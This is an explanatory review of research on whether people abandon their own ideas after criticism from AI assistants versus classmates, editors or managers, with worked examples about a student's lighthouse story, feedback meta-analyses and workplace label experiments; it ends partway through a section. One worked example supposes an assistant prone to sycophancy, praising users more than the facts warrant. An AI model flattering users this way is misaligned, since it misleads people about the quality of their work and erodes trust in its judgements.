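# How criticism from AI systems affects whether people abandon their own ideas

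## What giving up an idea means, and why the critic's identity might matter

People have long shown unfinished ideas to a friend, a teacher or a colleague before putting more work into them. Many now go first to an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers in ordinary language and will comment on a story, a business plan or a research proposal within seconds. Psychologists studied how people take criticism for decades before such programs existed, and newer research compares criticism from machines with criticism from people. Neither body of research has quite answered whether people give up their own ideas more readily when criticism comes from an AI than when the same words come from a person.

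Suppose a student on a writing course has an idea for a short story in which a lighthouse keeper starts getting letters meant for the previous keeper and answers them. She pastes a two-paragraph outline into an AI assistant and asks for an honest opinion. The assistant replies that the premise is derivative, that stories about misdirected letters are common, and that most readers will guess the ending. She can keep the idea, revise it (say, by making the letters come from a keeper who has not yet arrived), or drop it and start something else. She might have chosen differently if a classmate had made the same remarks in the same words.

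### What counts as giving up

People abandon an idea of their own when they stop working on it even though they could have kept or revised it. A student who runs out of time, or whose teacher forbids the topic, has therefore not abandoned the idea. Revision means changing an idea or a piece of work after feedback while continuing with it. The two can be hard to tell apart. If a student keeps the lighthouse in her story but throws out the letters, she may call it the same story and her teacher may not, so a researcher has to decide beforehand whose opinion counts.

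Most studies measure something close to abandonment rather than abandonment itself. One common measure is uptake, the share of suggestions in a feedback message that the recipient carries out. Uptake doesn't distinguish ignoring criticism from giving up the idea, because a student who ignores every remark and finishes the story has an uptake of zero, and so does a student who drops the story immediately.

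Workplace researchers favour the concept of withdrawal, which means pulling back from a task or job after criticism. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback*, include everything from daydreaming, lateness and absence to resignation. Researchers usually measure withdrawal by asking people what they intend to do. An employee can withdraw without having had an idea to give up, and a novelist who drops one plot to start a better one has abandoned an idea without withdrawing from the work.

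Losing confidence is also different from giving up an idea. Creative self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can produce good new ideas. Someone can lose much of it and still finish a story out of stubbornness. But the loss outlasts that one idea, and a student who has lost confidence is less hopeful about the next.

Many ideas should be abandoned, and a critic who talks people out of weak ones can save them weeks of work. An AI that doubled the rate at which students dropped their ideas could still be a good critic if the additional ideas they dropped were all poor. The harm to look for is people dropping good ideas, but anyone counting those should also count the bad ideas that people would otherwise have kept pursuing.

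### The experiment that would answer the question

Criticism from an AI usually differs from a classmate's in length, tone, speed and content, so comparing the two cannot show that the critic's identity caused any difference in people's responses. A label experiment can test this by giving everyone the same or equivalent feedback and varying only the source label, which is what recipients are told, truthfully or not, about who wrote the feedback.

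In the ideal experiment, participants bring their own ideas, and a panel of experienced readers who know nothing about the labels rates each one. After someone writes a criticism of each idea, researchers randomly assign whether the participant sees it attributed to an AI, a fellow student or a professional editor. Participants then make a choice with consequences, such as whether to spend three more paid working sessions on the original idea, a revised version or something new. The main result is the share of good ideas that participants drop under each label. The share of poor ideas they drop shows whether the same label also helps people give up ideas they should abandon.

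Each part of that design guards against a known weakness, and the first part is that people own the idea being criticized. Albright and Levy (1995), in *The effects of source credibility and performance rating discrepancy*, gave people invented ratings that supposedly came from their peers and an expert. They found that reactions depended on the source's credibility and on how far the rating differed from people's own. But the ratings concerned an ambiguous group task, so participants had no story of their own to give up.

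Morris and Maes (2026) came closer in *Same Feedback, Different Source*. They taught 148 people to make pictures with code and gave each learner comments on their program at four points in the tutorial. One language model wrote all the comments from one template, but some learners read that an AI had written them and others that a human teaching assistant had. Of the 50 people in the second group, 23 did not believe it, a problem that later studies should expect. Those 23 wrote shorter and simpler programs than learners who knew that their comments came from an AI. The people who accepted the human label, or were unsure, spent the most time on the task.

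The split between believers and disbelievers is interesting, but it was not random. A fair comparison therefore keeps every author in their randomly assigned group, whether or not they believed what they were told about the critic. Better still, real classmates and editors could read the ideas and sign their criticism, which would give authors less reason to doubt who wrote it.

Response speed can also distort the comparison. Because AI comments normally arrive at once and human ones do not, Morris and Maes delayed some of the openly AI-written comments by a minute to match the supposed human's pace. The delay alone led people to write more complex programs, so studies that compare AI and human labels need to use the same delay for every label.

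An experiment also has to record whether authors actually give up their ideas. In *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), 51 reviewers got AI comments on reviews they had written. Forty said they intended to revise, but only 29 did. An experiment that only asked authors about their plans could be wrong by a similar margin.

The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose authors drop 20% of their good ideas when a classmate criticises them and 30% when an AI does. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 290 good ideas under each label. If only three ideas in ten are good, that means nearly a thousand authors per label, each with work in progress that they care about. Many researchers have instead asked people to imagine a workplace, which is easier.

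### Two kinds of influence

The same criticism might affect people differently depending on who they think wrote it. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two ways other people change a person's judgement. Informational influence is accepting what another says "as evidence about reality" because one thinks they are more likely to be right. Normative influence is going along with others to avoid disapproval, whether or not one believes them.

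In one experiment, 101 students said which of three lines matched a fourth after learning other participants' answers. The experimenters had rigged those answers to be unanimous and plainly wrong on 12 of every 18 trials. Students who sat face to face with the others went along with the wrong answer 7.08 times on average. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons did so 5.92 times. When the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, which gave each student a reason not to let the others down, the average behind the partitions rose to 12.47.

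Writing one's own answer down first had the opposite effect. It cut the errors to fewer than three, even on an unsigned sheet that the student later threw away. (This is also a warning for the ideal experiment. Asking authors to score their own ideas before the criticism arrives may stiffen them against it.)

The student with the lighthouse story is alone with a program. Nobody is there to disapprove, and nobody will know whether she took the advice, so there is little normative influence and most of what remains is informational. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* describes private acceptance, a real change of opinion, as the normal result of informational influence, whereas people can go along with a group without believing it. If classmates sneer at her story, she may nod in the seminar and finish it at home. If an assistant's verdict sways her, it probably does so by convincing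 her, and then she has no reason to go back to the story later.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) describes earlier findings on machine influence as mixed: informational influence from robots grows when the task is uncertain, while normative influence is weaker but grows when the machine looks or behaves more like a person. Judging a story premise is a highly uncertain task. Deutsch and Gerard expected people to yield more when they doubt their own judgement, but to rely less on information from others whose judgement they also doubt. By that reasoning, beginners who doubt their own judgement but trust the machine's would be the most easily influenced.

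### From hearing criticism to acting on it

A person can be convinced by criticism and still keep working on the idea. The standard account of how people respond to feedback is the feedback process model in *Consequences of individual feedback on behavior in organizations* (Ilgen, Fisher and Taylor, 1979). In this model, the recipient perceives the feedback, accepts it as accurate or rejects it, feels some desire to respond, and then forms an intention. The source, the message and the recipient's character can each affect any of these steps. The student might misread "derivative" as a remark about her style, understand it but think it false, or think it true but not care.

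Zyberaj (2026), in *Examining the relationship between supervisory feedback characteristics and employee feedback processing*, pooled 24 studies of feedback from supervisors and sorted the results by these steps. The source's credibility, which in this model combines expertise with trust in the source's intentions, correlated at 0.56 with how people perceived the feedback, 0.48 with whether they accepted it, 0.32 with their desire to respond, and 0.25 with their intended response. The last number is based on only 407 people, and the correlations do not show causation. Still, the model predicts this decline, because other factors can intervene at every step. A source label could affect how the student reads her criticism much more than what she does next.

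The model also doesn't explain when criticism leads people to give up an idea. An employee whose manager finds fault with a report is supposed to write a better one, but an author can also abandon her idea. A credible critic makes her more likely to respond in some way. Whether she revises or gives up presumably depends on whether the criticism points to a problem she can fix, and whether she thinks she can fix it.

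### Reasons to expect a difference, in both directions

People might be more likely to abandon an idea after criticism from an AI because the criticism seems more accurate. Li and colleagues argue that employees see AI feedback as based on data and unaffected by moods or favouritism. Employees can tell themselves that a manager dislikes them or saw only half of their work, but they can't explain away a program's criticism like this. The researchers therefore expected AI criticism to do more damage to employees' belief in their own ability. They also expected a manager's criticism to cause more shame, since a failure hurts more when another person has witnessed it. Their experiments with 772 employees in China and the United States supported both predictions, and both shame and reduced belief in one's ability led to withdrawal. The study therefore gives one reason to expect more withdrawal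 after criticism from an AI than from a manager, and one reason to expect less.

*For me or against me?* (Chao and Choi, 2026) reports six experiments in which a total of 2,794 people imagined a dispute at work, with a manager or an AI system ruling for or against them. When the ruling went against them, participants thought it was fairer if it came from the AI, because the AI seemed unemotional. The difference shrank when the researchers reminded people that algorithms can carry human biases. Participants who thought the ruling was fair were also more willing to work productively on later tasks.

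That last detail could make an author more likely to abandon an idea but less likely to withdraw. A student who accepts "derivative" as a fair verdict may drop the lighthouse story without resentment and start another the same evening. A researcher who measured only withdrawal would report an improvement and miss the rise in abandonment.

On the other hand, criticism from an AI may be easy to dismiss. Students in *Writing With Machines and Peers* (2025) found AI comments quick, orderly and close to the marking criteria, but they valued classmates for understanding a piece's tone and intentions, which the AI sometimes missed. They also said that some classmates had not read the whole paper. A writer who thinks the AI has not understood her story has a reason to keep her idea.

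That defence probably comes more easily to experienced people. In *Artly*, Rajabli, Wiethoff and Zhang (2026) gave 38 digital artists AI comments on their own illustrations in progress. Most found the comments helpful, but the most proficient said they lacked specificity and depth. Similarly, among the reviewers who got AI comments on their reviews, the more experienced were less likely to change anything. Neither study measured whether anyone gave up, but the findings suggest that beginners, who have no settled standard of their own to judge the criticism against, may be more likely to do so.

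The critic's identity might matter largely because of perceived authority, which is how far the recipient believes the critic's verdict should settle the matter. A bad critic can have more perceived authority than a good one. Perceived authority becomes a problem when it is higher than the critic's record justifies.

### An updating example

Suppose the student thinks her idea has a 0.30 chance of being good. Finishing the story will take 3 units of effort. A good idea, once finished, brings her 20 units of whatever she wants from it, and a bad one brings nothing. Continuing is worthwhile if 20 times the chance that the idea is good exceeds 3, which means the chance must be above 0.15. Her estimate is 0.30, so she continues.

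She believes that the AI calls bad ideas weak 80% of the time and good ones 20% of the time, and that a classmate does so 60% and 40% of the time. Suppose there are 100 ideas like hers, 30 good and 70 bad. By her estimates, the AI would call 6 of the good ideas and 56 of the bad ones weak. If it calls her idea weak, the chance that the idea is good is 6 in 62, or about 0.10. That is below 0.15, so she stops. The classmate would call 12 good ideas and 42 bad ones weak. If the classmate also calls it weak, but she hasn't heard from the AI, the chance that it is good is 12 in 54, or about 0.22, so she carries on.

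Her reasoning is correct given what she believes about the AI, but whether her conclusion is right depends on whether that belief is true. If the AI is actually no better than the classmate, it calls 40% of good ideas weak, and students who reason as she does drop all the good ideas it calls weak. The table shows what happens to 100 ideas.

| What the students do | Good ideas they finish | Bad ideas they finish | Net gain |
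|---|---|---|---|
| Finish everything, whatever the critic says | 30 | 70 | 300 |
| Obey the AI, which is as accurate as they believe | 24 | 14 | 366 |
| Obey the AI, which is really no better than a classmate | 18 | 28 | 222 |

Compared with ignoring everyone, obeying a critic who deserves it gains 66 units, even though six good stories are abandoned, while obeying one who does not deserve it loses 78 units, with twelve good stories abandoned. Researchers running a label experiment could not distinguish these two situations without a rating of each idea.

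With these numbers, the label also matters only for a student who starts with a chance between about 0.21 and 0.41. Below that range she will stop after either critic's verdict, and above it she will continue after either. If the episode lowers her creative self-efficacy, so that she gives her next idea a chance of 0.20, a classmate's lukewarm remark will be enough to make her abandon it.

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or praise users more than the facts warrant. Suppose the student knows about it, and believes that the assistant calls only 30% of bad ideas and 3% of good ones weak. Praise then raises her estimate of the chance that her idea is good only slightly, from 0.30 to about 0.37. If the assistant calls the idea weak, her estimate falls to about 0.04, because she believes it says this ten times as often about bad ideas as about good ones. A reputation for flattery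 could therefore make people more likely to give up an idea after an assistant's rare criticism than after a severe editor's.

The example leaves out revision, which makes abandonment look more inevitable than it is. Suppose the AI's criticism also shows the student how to repair the ending, and one more unit of effort would raise the chance of a good story from 0.10 to 0.25. Continuing would then bring 5 units of value on average for 4 units of effort, so she should keep writing, even though the AI's verdict and her trust in it are unchanged.

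### One critic, many authors

A single AI model may judge a very large number of students, and it then repeats its errors across all of them. Classmates make different errors. One is tired of stories about letters and another loves them, so a good idea that the first dislikes may appeal to the second. If three classmates judge independently, and each wrongly calls 40% of good ideas weak, all three will call the same good idea weak only about 6% of the time. But a student who shows one model her outline three times may get the same mistake each time.

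Asking a different company's model helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. This figure may not carry over to story premises, which have no right answers. But Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a much looser judgement, and the models' departures from human ratings were correlated there too.

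Researchers call the general situation algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the original theoretical result that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each person who uses it and still leave people worse off overall than noisier, independent judges would. Relying on one critic may affect which good ideas are lost more than how many. If students all trust one model too much, they may all drop the same kind of good idea, so that nobody writes lighthouse stories, for example, whereas trusting a thousand different classmates too much would lead them to drop good ideas of every kind.

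Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think much of the worry is overdone. Their main case is hiring. They point out that if every firm uses the same algorithm, as many people end up without jobs as before, because the number of jobs has not changed and each rejected candidate makes room for another. They grant that this argument fails if candidates only have to clear a fixed score and there is no set number of places. Story ideas look much more like that case, because when a student drops hers, no other story takes its place.

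They take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm explores too little because it tends to favour known quantities over more uncertain candidates. An unusual story premise is a good example of an uncertain candidate. They suggest combining many different algorithms into one, which could do at least as well as keeping them separate, but they doubt this is practical.

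## What criticism from people does to persistence

We need to know how criticism from people affects persistence before we can tell whether AI criticism makes people give up ideas more readily. Psychologists who study feedback have mostly measured how well people perform a task afterwards. Fewer researchers have tracked whether people submit more ideas after a company or an online community turns theirs down.

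### Feedback helps on average and often does harm

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996), the best-known meta-analysis of feedback, pooled 607 effects from many separate studies, with 23,663 observations in total. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, so the typical person who got feedback did better than about 66% of the people who got none. But in more than a third of cases, feedback lowered performance.

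Chance explains some of those negative results. With about 39 observations per effect, a true benefit of 0.41 would come out negative roughly one time in ten. The actual share of negative results was over three times as large, so some feedback does make people perform worse.

Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is that feedback can direct a person's attention to the details of the task, to the effort of doing it well, or to the self, and that it works less well the closer attention moves to the self. If a classmate tells the student with the lighthouse story that the third letter gives away the ending, she will think about the third letter. If he tells her that she has no feel for endings, she will think about what sort of writer she is, which won't help her improve the story.

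In their theory, people whose feedback shows that their work falls short of a standard can try harder, lower the standard, reject the feedback, or give up on the standard altogether. The last response is the closest to abandoning an idea. But most of the studies they pooled measured performance, and people who have quit a task have no performance to measure.

*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) pooled 994 effects from 435 studies in education, with about 61,000 participants. It found an average benefit of 0.48 after excluding 35 extreme results. Only 17% of the effects were negative, about half of Kluger and DeNisi's share, but that may be too low. A quarter of the effects came from studies that compared students before and after feedback with no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Those studies showed a benefit of 0.63,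 against 0.42 for studies with a control group. Effects were also larger in journals than in dissertations, which suggests that researchers often fail to publish results in which feedback did nothing or did harm.

Feedback had a much larger effect when it contained more information. Rewards and punishments, which give students little information, had an average effect of 0.24. Telling students whether they were right, and what the right answer was, had an effect of 0.46. Feedback that also helped students understand their mistakes and manage their own work had an effect of 0.99, though that figure comes from only 42 effects.

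Persistence appears in this meta-analysis only as part of a category called motivation, together with self-efficacy, interest in the task for its own sake, and the sense of controlling one's own results. The average effect on this category was 0.33, and 21% of the effects were negative. Of the negative effects, 86% came from rewards or punishments that carried no useful information. This is mildly encouraging for critics who explain their criticism, but the average for the whole category doesn't measure whether students kept going.

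Feedback from fellow students had a larger effect than feedback from teachers (0.85 against 0.47). The 0.85 comes from only eight studies, so it is limited evidence for comparing an AI with a classmate.

### Learning from being told one is wrong

An author can only revise in response to criticism she has taken in. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reported five studies with 1,674 people in which bad news seemed to stop people learning. Eskreis-Winkler's *Oops!* describes one of them, a ten-question quiz on customer service for more than 300 telemarketers. Each question had two possible answers, so a telemarketer who heard that she was wrong could work out the right answer. Across the five studies, people still learned less from hearing that they were wrong than from hearing that they were right.

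*You Think Failure Is Hard?*, a later review by the same two psychologists, gives two reasons. Failure threatens people's view of themselves, so they avoid paying attention to it. Failure also gives less direct information, because someone told "that was wrong" still has to work out what would have been right.

*Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing* (Keith, Horvath and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that repeated the work, each with 260 participants. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers publicly fixed their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. People saw pairs of invented symbols and guessed, for example, which one stood for an animal. The program told some people that all three of their guesses were correct and others that all three were incorrect, whatever they had chosen. In a later test, people saw the same pairs but answered the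 reverse question, such as which symbol stood for a non-living object. The table gives the percentage of correct test answers, where guessing would score 50%.

| Condition | After hearing "incorrect" | After hearing "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| People could earn money for right answers | 52% | 88% |
| People could lose money for wrong answers | 70% | 79% |
| Verdict only | 62% | 86% |
| Verdict and the right answer | 75% | 85% |

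The payments in the first two rows were identical but described differently. Some people heard that they would get 50 cents for taking part and another 50 cents for each right answer. Others heard that they had two dollars and would lose 50 cents for each wrong answer. When people stood to lose money, the gap between good and bad news shrank from 37 points to 9, too small to distinguish from chance. Showing the right answer also shrank the gap, but the evidence is weaker because the two gaps in the lower rows differed significantly only after Keith and colleagues adjusted for people's tendency towards negative emotions and their attitudes to error. People did not learn more from failure than from success in either experiment.

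The symbol task may also exaggerate the problem. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* points out that people who learn nothing from the feedback may still answer consistently, which raises their scores after positive feedback and lowers them after negative feedback. For example, someone who chose the left-hand symbol as the animal and ignored the verdict will later choose the right-hand symbol as the object. That second answer counts as correct if the program called her first guess correct, and as a mistake if it called her first guess incorrect.

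This could produce a gap like the one in the first row of the table even if both groups learned equally well. Suppose that in each group 40 of every 100 people learn from the verdict, 37 ignore it and answer consistently, and 23 guess. After good news, the learners, the consistent people and half of the guessers get the answer right, so the average score would be 88.5%. After bad news, only the learners and half of the guessers do, so it would be 51.5%. Those scores are almost exactly the ones in the first row, though this doesn't prove that it happened. Explaining the second row in the same way requires assuming that the threat of losing money cut the number of people who ignored the verdict and answered consistently from 37 to about 9.

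Gok and Fyfe (2022), in *Learning from Failure with Self vs Task Focused Feedback*, used the symbol task to test an idea close to Kluger and DeNisi's about attention. Some participants read "You answered this question incorrect!" and others "The answer was incorrect!" If criticism does harm by drawing attention to the self, the impersonal wording should help. Among 203 students, those told they were right scored 94% and those told they were wrong scored 72%, and the wording made no significant difference. It also made no significant difference among 324 online workers, who scored 73% and 65%. The online workers also rated how far the first round had undermined their self-esteem, and those told they were wrong did not report more damage than the rest.

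That result counts against the view that people learn less because failure hurts their pride. But replacing "you" with "the answer" is a tiny change compared with telling a writer, "I have high standards and I believe you can meet them." The online workers may also have misread the screen, which showed their own answer beside the verdict.

*Learning from failure* (2024) reports six preregistered experiments of this kind with 1,306 people. People again learned less after bad news, whether the message was about them or their answer, and whether they expected the task to be easy or hard. The exception was a task based on a rule. When people received a short explanation of the rule after hearing whether they were right, those told they were wrong did no worse than the others, and in some conditions they learned new material better.

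This agrees with the classroom evidence that explanations matter, and it suggests one way a bare verdict could lead to abandonment. A student who hears "derivative" and stops listening has no revision in mind, so she must choose between keeping the story as it is and abandoning it. If she hears the critic explain how a less familiar version might work, she can revise it instead. Participants in these experiments didn't face that choice, though, because they were guessing about meaningless symbols and had no ideas of their own to defend or drop.

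### What people do after a rejection

Dropping one idea is different from no longer sharing ideas. After criticism, a student might give up a story but bring her class three new outlines the next month. Or she might finish the story in private and never show anyone her work again. A researcher who counts submissions would count her as persisting in the first case and quitting in the second, although she abandoned an idea only in the first.

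Deichmann and van den Ende (2014), in *Rising from Failure and Learning from Success*, counted submissions in the archive of a multinational company's suggestion scheme, which held 1,792 radical ideas from 908 employees over 12 years. To their surprise, earlier failures rather than earlier successes made employees more likely to submit again. However, employees with an earlier success did better when they returned.

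In *What happens when you reject employees' ideas?*, Deichmann adds that employees who came back after a rejection were likely to be turned down again. He suggests that some people take a rejection as a challenge, while others find it easier to try again because they now expect less. He also attributes their persistence to how companies handle rejections, since employees have less to fear when only they and the review committee know about a rejection and when the scheme doesn't affect their ordinary appraisals.

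Rejections weren't randomly assigned. The keenest employees submit the most ideas, so they get the most rejections, and they would probably have submitted more ideas anyway. Employees whose ideas were accepted may also have submitted fewer new ones because they were busy putting the accepted ones into practice. So the archive gives good reason to doubt that rejection usually stops people from submitting ideas, but weaker reason to think it encourages them.

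Employees usually can't carry out a radical idea that their company has refused, so their dropping it is weak evidence about whether criticism makes people abandon ideas they could still pursue. A student who shows her outline to a classmate or an AI, however, can ignore the response and keep writing.

Persistence does little good if people return with equally weak ideas. Deichmann and van den Ende advise evaluators to discuss with employees why an idea failed and to pair them with colleagues who have succeeded before. The advice is sensible, but they did not test it.

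Piezunka and Dahlander (2019), in *Idea Rejected, Tie Formed*, studied about 70,000 organisations that had invited ideas from the public online, and 1.3 million people who had contributed. Many organisations never reply to ideas they don't use. Newcomers who received an explicit rejection were more likely to submit again than newcomers who heard nothing. The effect was stronger when the rejection included an explanation, and stronger still when the explanation was written in a style similar to the contributor's. Piezunka and Dahlander interpret this to mean that a rejection shows newcomers that the organisation is interested in hearing from them. It's also possible that organisations chose to answer people who already seemed likely to return.

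Users of Reddit, a site where people vote each other's contributions up or down, seem to react similarly. Lewis (2026), in *Selling Advice*, reproduces the abstract of a study by Deolankar, Fong and Sriram, who found that users posted more after receiving downvotes than after receiving no feedback, and found no evidence that downvotes drove people away. But users whose first posts expressed extreme views were less extreme in later posts, which the researchers attribute to concern for their reputation. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, this looks more like normative influence than informational influence, since a downvote shows disapproval without giving reasons.

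The online studies are hard to apply to AI assistants because they compare a negative response with silence. Someone who submits an idea to a company may wait months without learning whether anyone read it, so even a rejection suggests that someone did. An AI assistant answers everyone within seconds. If rejected contributors return because a person took the trouble to read their work, the same words from an AI may do less to bring them back. A fair test would compare criticism from an AI with criticism from a person, with a reply certain in both cases.

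### Losing the wish to continue

The averages in these records could hide a minority whom criticism stops completely. In *Creative Mortification* (2014), the psychologist Ronald Beghetto used the title phrase for a person's loss of willingness to pursue a particular creative aspiration after a bad result, such as a harsh review or a failed audition. If the student drops the lighthouse story and starts another, she has abandoned an idea but not an aspiration. Creative mortification would mean she no longer wants to write fiction, though she might still paint or propose ideas at work.

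Beghetto relied on people's own accounts of earlier setbacks, and linked giving up to both shame and the belief that one cannot improve. The two would probably do more harm together than separately. Someone who is ashamed of a story still has a reason to try again if she thinks she can learn to write better, and someone who thinks her talent is fixed may not be bothered by the criticism if she feels no shame. Such accounts can mislead, because people who gave up may remember their critics as crueller than they were, or may have decided only afterwards that they had no talent.

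If shame is a major reason criticism makes people give up their aspirations, criticism from an AI might be less likely to have that effect when no one else sees it. But a beginner who already suspects she has no talent could still be vulnerable, since Li and colleagues found that criticism from an AI harmed people's belief in their own ability more than criticism from a manager did.

Creative self-efficacy should offer some protection. Confident people should need more criticism before they stop, as in the earlier worked example, and should more easily believe that they can fix the problems the critic found.

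Liu, Pei and Pang (2025), in *Exploring the Interplay Between Creative Self-Efficacy, Mindset, and Creativity*, tested how confidence affects people's work after criticism. They measured how confident students at a Chinese university were in their own creativity (their creative self-efficacy) and how strongly the students believed that anyone can develop creativity. The students then thought of unusual uses for everyday objects and solutions to a practical problem, such as classmates who keep interrupting a lesson. After a five-minute break, every student read that an anonymous evaluator, who did not actually exist, had found their creativity below average and their ideas limited and unoriginal. The students then did a second round with new objects and a new problem, and Liu and colleagues compared the two rounds for the 117 students who hadn't seen through the deception.

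Confidence alone didn't predict how students' work changed on any of the six measures. It mattered only in combination with beliefs about creativity, and only for the practical problem. Among students who had little faith that creativity can develop, the more confident ones produced more solutions after the criticism. Among students who strongly believed it can, the more confident ones produced more original solutions, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who see creativity as fixed respond to criticism by trying to prove themselves, so they produce more answers, while people who think they can improve try to do better work.

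The evidence for this account is thin. If a researcher runs six independent tests at the 5% level and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is about 26%. Every student also received the same criticism, so nobody can tell whether confidence changed their response to criticism or just their second attempt at a task. A comparison group that read something neutral would have helped to distinguish the two.

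The students also had no opportunity to give up. The second round lasted only a few minutes and used new objects and a new problem, so they could not return to an idea that the supposed evaluator had criticised. A better test of whether confidence protects ideas would let students choose between developing one of their criticised solutions and starting on a new problem, and would last long enough for the choice to require some sacrifice.

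## Experiments comparing negative feedback from AI and from managers

Some companies already use AI to score employees' work and suggest improvements, so management researchers have a practical reason to compare criticism from an AI with criticism from a manager. They mostly run label experiments, and the clearest result is that people feel less shame when an AI criticises them. They disagree much more about whether people then put in more effort or less.

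### Less shame but less confidence

Li and colleagues ran three experiments. In two of them, 293 employees in China and 207 in the United States imagined working at a media company and reading a monthly report on their performance. The report described their work as late and full of errors, and ranked them in the bottom 30% of the department. About half the participants read that the report came from their immediate supervisor, and the rest that it came from an AI system.

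In the other experiment, Li and colleagues asked 272 employees in China to suggest as many features as they could for a coffee area where a company's staff could work. Everyone was then told that they ranked in the bottom 30% on this creative task and advised to broaden their knowledge, observe more keenly and develop their imagination. The feedback came from "Manager Wang" for 135 people and from an AI system for the other 137. It was fictitious in both cases, since everyone received it regardless of how good their ideas were.

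Participants rated their shame and confidence from 1 to 5. The confidence questions measured creative self-efficacy in the coffee-area experiment and participants' belief in their ability to do their job in the other two.

| Experiment | Shame, manager | Shame, AI | Confidence, manager | Confidence, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, monthly report | 3.59 | 3.34 | 2.61 | 2.37 |
| United States, monthly report | 3.47 | 3.05 | 3.45 | 2.63 |
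| China, coffee area | 3.04 | 2.67 | 2.83 | 2.46 |

In all three experiments, people felt less ashamed but also less confident after criticism from the AI than after criticism from the manager. Both gaps in the coffee-area experiment were modest, at 0.37 points, or slightly under 0.4 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one criticized by Manager Wang would be more ashamed about 60% of the time. Because every participant received criticism, we can't tell how much either critic lowered confidence, only that the AI group ended up with less.

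Shame and low confidence could each make people withdraw from work, so the AI group's lower shame and lower confidence should have opposite effects. Li and colleagues estimated each effect by multiplying the difference between the groups by the change in intended withdrawal associated with one point on that measure. In the American experiment, the AI group scored 0.42 points lower on shame than the manager group, and each point of shame was associated with 0.23 points more intended withdrawal, so lower shame accounted for about 0.10 points less withdrawal. The AI group also scored 0.83 points lower on confidence, and each lost point was associated with 0.15 points more withdrawal, so lower confidence accounted for about 0.12 points more withdrawal.

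In the coffee-area experiment, the effect on intended withdrawal was -0.09 through shame and +0.08 through creative self-efficacy. The two nearly cancelled out, for a combined change of -0.01 on a five-point scale.

The source of criticism can also affect withdrawal independently of shame and confidence. Among Americans with equal shame and equal confidence, those in the AI group intended to withdraw 0.34 points less than those in the manager group. Adding the effects through shame and confidence gives a total of about 0.3 points less intended withdrawal after AI criticism, although Li and colleagues describe their findings as a "dark side" of AI feedback. They report no such total for the coffee-area experiment.

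The estimates of the two paths are also less certain than the differences in the table, because Li and colleagues randomly assigned the critic but couldn't randomly assign shame or confidence. People who are easily ashamed may think about missing work for other reasons, in which case reducing their shame wouldn't make them less likely to miss work.

Intending to withdraw from work is very different from abandoning an idea. Participants rated statements such as "I will have thoughts of being absent", although the company was imaginary and they earned less than one US dollar for the session. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they measured intentions rather than behaviour. They did not ask whether participants would keep, revise or drop any of their suggestions for the coffee area.

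The criticism gave people little reason to drop any particular suggestion. Someone who had proposed soundproof booths and a herb garden learned only that her performance was poor, not which idea was weak. The advice about knowledge and imagination was about her rather than her ideas, and Kluger and DeNisi's theory predicts that such feedback works badly. By contrast, an AI assistant that calls a story premise derivative gives the writer a reason to doubt that specific idea.

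### What people believe they know about AI

Li and colleagues expected AI criticism to hurt most when people think they understand AI. Before the coffee-area task, participants took a quiz about AI whose questions had no factual answers. The researchers told about half of them that they had beaten 90% of test-takers and told the rest that they had beaten only 10%. The table gives participants' creative self-efficacy after the criticism.

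| What people heard about their quiz result | After the manager's criticism | After the AI's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 90% of test-takers | 3.07 | 2.40 |
| Better than 10% of test-takers | 2.61 | 2.52 |

The AI's criticism left people less confident than the manager's criticism did, but only among those who believed they knew a lot about AI. Li and colleagues think this is because such people see AI as accurate and impartial, so they take its criticism more seriously.

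The results don't fit that explanation very well. If a sense of expertise makes AI criticism more damaging, the supposed experts should be much less confident after it than the supposed novices. They were only 0.12 points less confident, which could easily be chance. The difference was larger after criticism from the manager, when the supposed experts were 0.46 points more confident than the supposed novices.

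A simpler explanation is that the flattering quiz result raised people's confidence, and that the AI's criticism undid this boost while Manager Wang's did not. That would still be a disadvantage of AI criticism, but it might have little to do with knowledge of AI. Giving some participants a geography quiz instead would help separate the two explanations.

The American experiment provides some support for Li and colleagues, because the researchers asked people how much they knew about AI without flattering any of them. Among people who rated their knowledge highly, confidence was 1.22 points lower after AI criticism than after a supervisor's. Among those who rated it low, the gap was 0.37 points, too small to distinguish clearly from zero. But people who claim to know a lot about AI may differ from others in many ways, including their initial confidence.

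The student with the lighthouse story may use an AI assistant every day but never have finished a piece of fiction. If Li and colleagues are right, she will give the assistant's criticism more weight because she is familiar with AI, and her inexperience as a writer will leave her with little basis for disputing it. A professional novelist who has barely used AI would be in the opposite position. Researchers who want to know which beginners are vulnerable should therefore measure both their experience with AI and their experience in the craft.

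### Tasks with right answers and tasks without

People may trust an AI to check a calculation but doubt that it can judge a matter of taste. *A Human-Machine Comparative Study on Employee Motivation for Performance Improvement* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024) used four experiments with 598 people in China to test whether the type of task matters. A journal version appeared in *Acta Psychologica Sinica* in 2025.

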